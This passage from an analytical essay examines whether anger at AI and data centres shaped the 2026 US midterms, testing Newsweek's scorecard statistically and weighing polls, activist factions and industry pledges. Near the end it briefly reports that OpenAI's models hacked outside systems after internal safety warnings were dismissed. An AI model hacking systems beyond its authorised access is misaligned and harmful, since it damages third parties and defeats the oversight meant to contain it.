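The industry's money could have hurt Graham by making the nickname believable. It could also have won her some votes, but not enough. Comparing voters who saw the ads with similar voters who didn't, such as those in towns on either side of a television market boundary, would help separate these effects. But the comparison wouldn't reveal which attack hurt her when a single thirty-second ad attacks data centres, high prices and loyalty to Trump.

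### Thirteen of fifteen

Newsweek's scorecard of Congress classed 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI boosters, and the magazine concluded that the lawmakers most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. But its article doesn't give the share of boosters among all House Republicans, so the figure doesn't show whether boosters lost more often than their colleagues. If 87% of all House Republicans were boosters, 13 out of 15 is what we would expect if both groups lost at the same rate.

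The nearest substitute comes from NOTUS. Of the 118 Republicans it classified, from both chambers, nearly 70% were generally positive about AI and fewer than 15% were critical. At 70%, a random group of 15 House Republicans would include 10.5 boosters on average. The chance of getting 13 or more is the sum of the chances of exactly 13, 14 and 15:

105 × 0.7¹³ × 0.3² + 15 × 0.7¹⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.092 + 0.031 + 0.005 ≈ 0.13

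(There are 105 ways to choose which 13 of the 15 are boosters, and 15 ways to choose 14.) About one random group in eight would therefore look at least as lopsided as Newsweek's. The answer changes a great deal with the assumed share:

| Boosters among all House Republicans | Expected among 15 | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| 60% | 9 | 3% |
| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |
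| 90% | 13.5 | 82% |

Newsweek would have found something remarkable if only half of House Republicans were AI boosters. NOTUS's figure is a rough guide, because its reporter called the sorting subjective and could classify only members who had said or proposed enough about AI. NOTUS found a sharp partisan divide, but Newsweek, which used different criteria, found the two parties' averages close on every subject except data centres.

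Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024. If 70% of those members were boosters, 13 of 154 boosters lost (8%), compared with 2 of 66 others (3%). This apparently large difference in risk depends on very few people. If two of the defeated boosters had kept their seats and two other Republicans had lost theirs, the rates would have been 7% and 6%.

Newsweek made its count on November 4, before several states had finished counting votes. Democrats gained at least 44 seats compared with 2024. Some of these will have been open or redrawn, but the final number of defeated Republicans is probably well above 15. A complete list could strengthen or eliminate the pattern.

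The 15 were also not a random group, because incumbents who lose usually represent closely divided districts. Eight of Newsweek's 13 boosters had won by less than 4 points in 2024, including Ryan Mackenzie and Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, whose defeats the organisers in In These Times attribute partly to their support for AI and data centres. Members with such narrow majorities would probably have lost in a strong Democratic year whatever they thought of AI. The number of boosters in the Republican Party can explain why most of the losers were boosters, and together these two factors can explain nearly all of the pattern in Newsweek's figures.

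The Senate figure is also wrong. Newsweek writes that two of five defeated Republican incumbents, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. Reaching 60% requires counting Graham as the third, and Newsweek includes her because of the money spent on her, not because of her score. One of the two, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, had entered the race as a House member seeking an open seat, so she doesn't seem to belong among defeated senators. Taken at face value, 40% is lower than the 70% expected from NOTUS's figure, but five people are far too few to show that boosters did better.

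In These Times makes a similar argument about Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government contracts. About half of the incumbents who took its money lost, including six of the eight who received the most from its executives. That is a high rate of defeat, but donors often favour candidates in close races, who are the most likely to lose.

A better study would include every House Republican, including the winners. Researchers could measure how much each member's vote share changed from 2024, then compare boosters and sceptics whose districts had voted similarly for president. This would count a booster who won by 3 points instead of 15, whom Newsweek's method leaves out.

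### Whether AI moved votes

After the state elections of November 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind. Pollsters asked about this in 2026, and Marx reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Large majorities in every closely fought Senate state opposed having a data centre in their community, and most of those opposed voted for Democrats.

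Those results are the best evidence that the issue moved votes, but voters can call something a major factor and still vote as they would have without it. For example, someone who has voted for Democrats since 1992 may sincerely cite data centres, prices and Trump as major factors in doing so again.

The link between opposing data centres and voting Democratic could also arise from party loyalty alone. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), University of Massachusetts pollsters report that in August, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. If 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans with those views all voted for their own party, 76 of the 128 opponents (59%) would have voted Democratic without the issue changing anyone's vote. Most Republican voters in the CBS exit polls also opposed a local data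 centre, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

The Massachusetts pollsters say only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's defeat. That caution is reasonable, because most polls couldn't detect a shift big enough to decide many close races. If only one voter in fifty switched from a Republican to a Democrat because of data centres, the margin would change by 4 points.

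On the other reading, data centres were a vivid example of things that already made people angry. "This election was about costs and corruption," the Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek. He said voters saw companies get tax breaks while their own utility bills went up, and concluded that powerful people had rigged the system. A candidate could talk about both complaints by pointing to a local data centre. Voters might respond out of real concern about those issues without being opposed to AI.

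Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) gives evidence for and against the claim in its title. Only 3% of voters in NBC's October poll had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, and campaign operatives in both parties had said that attacks on data centres weren't working well. Tech Oversight argues the opposite, since campaigns test their messages before spending heavily on them. That is a fair point, but campaigns also copy one another's messages.

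Reason also cites an analysis posted on X which found that Democrats who led their advertising with data centres tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. The magazine suggests this was because Republicans had turned against data centres too, leaving Democrats with less to attack. Or Democrats may have used the message most in conservative districts, where they needed Republican votes and would have done worse anyway. Without a comparison of similar districts, the finding doesn't show that the ads failed.

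Reason concludes that voters punished Trump and his party over data centres, mainly because voters linked the centres to electricity prices. The magazine favours data centres, so it had no motive to reach this conclusion. But the conclusion rests on the election result, and Reason itself says that Republicans were unpopular on almost everything.

Contests that the national swing towards Democrats can't explain would be more informative about whether AI moved votes. In California, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat friendly to the technology industry, lost to a progressive. The organisers in In These Times describe the race as a proxy battle over AI. His defeat fits the view that AI moved votes, although he had already nearly lost to another progressive in 2022. In New York's 12th District, though, the candidate best known for regulating AI lost the Democratic primary after millions of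 dollars of advertising for and against him.

Politicians and companies will act on what they think happened, even if no one can prove it. Amazon has said it will stop using non-disclosure agreements for data centres, the kind of secrecy that angered residents of Tucson.

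## What limits the political force of public anger

Public anger has already kept data centres out of many towns. The indifference argument includes a more ambitious forecast, that AI policy will change once enough people see how little elites care. So far the federal government has responded mainly with voluntary agreements. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, and opponents of AI blame the same people but disagree about what to do.

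### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm that works for Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people in January and ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, even though AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Jasmine Sun said in Bankless' *AI Populism* (2026), a podcast interview, that war in the Middle East had gained the second most.

Polls closer to the election also put AI near the bottom of voters' priorities. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that 3% of 1,952 registered voters surveyed in late October called data centres the most important issue in their vote, ranking them 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the survey and had reason to welcome a low number, but NBC's October poll also found 3%. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the issues that drove votes,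 at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Newsweek). These results don't show that AI has lost importance since January, because each pollster used a different list of issues.

A small calculation shows how a very lopsided opinion can move few votes. Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 760 oppose a data centre in their community, the same share as in the NBC and CBS exit polls. Opponents lead by 52 points. Now suppose that only the 3% who call data centres their most important issue would change their vote over them, that all of these people are opponents, and that 60% of them already support the candidate who promises restrictions. The other 40% switch, and each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other:

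1,000 × 3% × 40% × 2 = 24 votes, or 2.4 points

With Buchanan's 1%, the shift is only 0.8 points. Either shift could decide a close race but not a safe seat. If both candidates promise restrictions, nobody has a reason to switch. The true effect could be larger, since people sometimes change their vote over an issue they rank third or fourth.

Voters' own accounts are a poor guide to how often that happens. The October survey split its sample at random. When one half was asked how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half was first asked whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. This 24-point gap suggests that NBC's exit poll, in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, exaggerates their effect. In that poll, 90% said the same about government corruption and 89% about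 the cost of living.

Sun replies that voters don't think of AI as a separate issue. The top five in the Blue Rose ranking were the cost of living, the economy, corruption, inflation and health care, and a politician can connect AI to all of them. Lundry similarly argues that people can't vote down grocery prices but can vote down a data centre they think will raise their electricity bill. In the October survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited data centres themselves. This is some of the best evidence that feeling ignored affects how people vote, although respondents could have had almost any neglected issue in mind.

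An issue can rank low among voters' concerns and still hurt politicians who neglect it. According to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in Blue Rose's polling, yet few politicians would consider abortion safe to ignore.

The industry can still benefit between elections when few voters treat AI as a priority. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business lobbyists have the most influence over issues that voters aren't following. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% chose the cost of living and 6% chose AI or data centres. Staff who expect no punishment from voters can more easily give lobbyists what they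 want. The staff surveyed may answer differently now that they have seen the midterm campaign.

Interest in AI could also fade. A *Bankless* host compared it to cryptocurrency, which Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked in 2023 without exciting many voters. Sun thinks AI is different because employers push their staff to use it, data centres appear in people's neighbourhoods, and AI leaders say it will take jobs.

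### A shared target without a shared programme

Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both denounce the billionaires behind AI, but their demands have little in common, and other critics want different things. Sanders wants to halt data centre construction and, according to Sun, also treats AI as a new argument for single-payer health care and a tax on billionaires. Bannon signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race.

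| Who | Main demands | Would it slow AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | No new data centres, a billionaire tax, single-payer health care | Yes, if the halt were national |
| Bannon | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Yes, for the most advanced models |
| Penniman | Product-liability rules and a federal agency to evaluate AI before release | Possibly |
| Mamo | Job training, perhaps rules on AI layoffs, no national ban on data centres | Probably not |
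| Stop the AI Race | Chief executives commit to pause if all the others do | Yes, if they all agreed |

Bannon's audience doesn't necessarily want what he wants. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home. A conservative voter could therefore join Sanders in opposing a local data centre without agreeing to slow AI down.

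Opponents don't need a shared programme to block a measure. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a provision to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. K-12 Dive reports that opponents had argued it would endanger children online, a concern that senators who disagreed on most other issues could share.

Local ballot results suggest that voters agree less about procedures than about particular projects. Lundry counted 47 local measures on the November 3 ballot, slightly more than other trackers did. In six votes on particular projects, the side that wanted restrictions averaged 79%. In five votes on rules for making decisions, such as requiring a public vote on large developments, it averaged 51%. Excluding one heavy defeat in North Dakota, the second average was still only 57%. The measures on rules never mentioned data centres, so some voters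 may not have known what the rules were for. Even so, people who reject the same project can easily disagree about who should decide on the next one.

Anger over job losses is even harder to turn into policy, because there is no single project to reject. Mamo told a Newsweek panel, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet." He suggested rules for layoffs caused by AI but admitted that officials would struggle to identify those layoffs. A company that starts using AI to handle a tenth of its customer calls might also cut staff that month because sales are down, and even its managers may not know how many of those jobs AI replaced.

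### What an attack on elites adds to a message

If exposing elites' indifference has political force of its own, attacks on elites should persuade people better than messages about jobs, children or safety. Experiments on populist campaigning in general give some reason to doubt that they do. In *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric* (2024), Yaoyao Dai and Alexander Kustov asked Americans to choose between pairs of realistic campaign messages from imaginary candidates. The candidates' policy positions affected people's choices, but populist language, such as attacks on elites, had no clear effect.

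The Center for Working-Class Politics, a left-wing research group, found a somewhat better result for populists. Its *Commonsense Solidarity* (2021) tested messages on 2,000 working-class voters in five swing states, and populist messages about class did at least as well as the other main kinds of Democratic message. Neither study was about AI, whose leaders are unusually rich and have made memorable public comments about other people's jobs.

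In the AI experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's pessimistic message increased support for government intervention without attacking anyone. To test whether an attack would increase support further, researchers would need a version in which he made the same promise to protect workers and also accused AI executives of contempt.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults. One question quoted an AI executive's prediction that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, much as Sanders did in his viral video. The main reaction was fear rather than anger at the executive, with 48% expressing fear of AI replacing workers or firm opposition to it.

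People reacted most viscerally to a question about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced sexualised images of women and children. Their anger crossed the usual political lines, and many blamed Musk personally. That could mean children's safety is the stronger message, or that an attack on a powerful man works when he is famous and the harm is specific. The survey can't separate these explanations because the question combined both and every respondent heard it.

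Most respondents knew too little about AI companies to tell them apart. An advertisement exposing one company's indifference may therefore damage all of them, including any that have accepted regulation.

Alex Bores's campaign for Congress in New York came close to a real-world test. Sun said in May that Bores had been about third in the polls until the AI industry's super PAC attacked him. Bores then advertised that AI billionaires hated him, rose to compete for first place, and finished second. His rise suggests that exposing powerful opponents can help a candidate, but the attacks also made him better known, and a rival AI group spent heavily on his behalf.

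In a better test, all voters would read the same proposal, such as mandatory safety testing. One group would first read a passage about contemptuous executives, another about lost jobs and a third about harm to children, while a control group would read only the proposal. Researchers should then count how many people contact their representative, since far more of Battiston's participants said they would sign a petition than signed one.

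### An argument any faction can use

The accusation that elites don't care about ordinary people doesn't settle what to do about AI, since it is as compatible with a tax as with a pause. Mamo found that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. This leaves politicians a lot of freedom to decide what the public is asking for. Sun says that people who already wanted stricter rules on online speech now cite AI as a reason for them.

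AI safety groups have an especially difficult choice, because many of their members worry most about extinction. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. At most a couple of hundred people attended the Stop the AI Race protest, though it was held in a city with a long tradition of protest. To win over many more voters, these groups would probably have to talk about jobs, children and data centres.

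Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks AI safety advocates' main assets are their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both. He also worries that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will drop the issue of human extinction. Suppose a bill contains protections for children, help with electricity costs and safety tests for the most advanced models. If its sponsors have to give something up to pass it, they will be tempted to drop the safety tests, because few voters asked for them.

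Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, says that Congress will act on AI anyway and that whoever is organised will shape the law. He thinks a safety movement without allies won't get its tests into the bill. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that issue.

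The Senate's 2025 vote partly supports McCoy. Arguments about children's safety helped preserve the states' power to regulate AI, which California and New York later used to pass laws on catastrophic risks. But the vote did not require senators to write safety rules, and Leicht expects the trouble to come in writing them.

Language that stirs up a crowd can damage a speaker's credibility and make it harder to negotiate with senators. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

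### Promises from companies and the White House

AI companies and the Trump administration have responded to some of the public's complaints. In March 2026 seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to pay for all the new power generation their data centres need, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), and for grid upgrades, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented the pledge as a better approach than Sanders's ban.

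OpenAI's April policy paper went well beyond electricity. Besides the public wealth fund, it suggested higher corporate taxes and a 32-hour working week, which Sanders has also proposed. In *AI populism's warning shots*, Sun calls the paper "surprisingly progressive" and notes that it even criticised the concentration of wealth in "firms like OpenAI".

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document commits the companies to four layers of checks, some carried out by outside evaluators and independent board members. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding".

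| Promise | What it offers | What would make it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Companies pay for new power generation and grid upgrades | The companies' word |
| OpenAI's policy paper | Higher corporate taxes, a shorter working week, a public wealth fund | New laws |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside evaluation, board oversight | The companies' word |

The pledge offered residents what many of them most wanted but did not calm the opposition. Higher electricity bills were still the most common worry about data centres in October, at 23%, and candidates campaigned on them until election day. Some voters may not have heard of the pledge, and others may not have believed it. One practical reason to doubt it, according to Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, an industry group, is that companies may not be able to build power plants fast enough.

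OpenAI's paper is harder to judge. A company can't shorten the national working week by itself, so proposing a law is a reasonable way to support the idea. But OpenAI risks little by proposing a law that is unlikely to pass. It could show it is serious by lobbying for higher taxes on itself as hard as it has lobbied against rules it dislikes.

The accord covers safety but not jobs or household bills. On safety, most Americans want the government to keep AI under control, but the accord leaves the companies to police themselves. On the day the companies signed it, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

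The signatories and their allies don't agree on what the accord is for. Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The text mentions future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Doing so would make the accord a first step towards what people asked for, but legislators could instead cite it as a reason not to act, which would help to defuse the demand.

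### What has changed in Washington

The Trump administration has shifted its position slightly. In 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most advanced AI models for national security risks for up to a month before their release, according to Newsday (2026). Developers can decline to take part. Less than two weeks before he signed the order, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's lead in AI.

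Other federal action has gone in the opposite direction. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" AI and signed an order telling the federal government to call it "Super Intelligence". The next day the Senate vote on data centres and energy costs failed.

Congress has been more willing to act against a specific harm with clear victims. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it 409 to 2. Support for the law didn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI executives, and the law places few limits on how companies develop their models.

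None of these measures forces an AI company to delay a model or share its profits. It is also hard to attribute them to elites' exposure to public anger. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of alarming safety failures, and the vetting order concerns national security. Public anger may have made it riskier for officials to do nothing, and Sun noticed that policymakers in Washington who had seemed paralysed in February were scrambling to produce plans for AI by late March. But officials might still have reacted to AI models that hacked other companies if they had been less afraid of voters.

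### What a settlement would need

Leicht's argument points towards a narrow settlement in which officials and experts would negotiate rules for the most dangerous models without waiting for agreement on data centres or jobs. This would be easier to design and might reduce the risks he cares about most, but it would leave most people without a say, which is one of the things they are angry about. Leicht acknowledges the gap between the small community of people who think they are insiders and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

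Sun thinks only a much broader deal can end the conflict peacefully. She wants a "grand bargain" that addresses the public's main fears about AI and meaningfully redistributes the gains. She doesn't yet know what it would contain, and the hardest part may be finding enough money.

Suppose a public fund owned 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic. In late September, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was hoping for one of more than $2 trillion. At those valuations, the fund's stake would be worth about $170 billion, or $630 for each of roughly 270 million American adults. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each adult would get about $25. Even if it owned both companies outright, the annual payment would be only about $500.

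A government could raise far more by taxing the many other companies that profit from AI, and the two developers may become much more valuable. The government could also give the money only to workers who lose their jobs, but then officials would have to decide which losses AI had caused, the problem Mamo couldn't solve for layoffs. Workers may also need compensation before AI has produced the wealth to pay for it. Sun's nightmare is AI that can cause economic havoc but can't yet cure cancer or make the economy grow by 10% a year.
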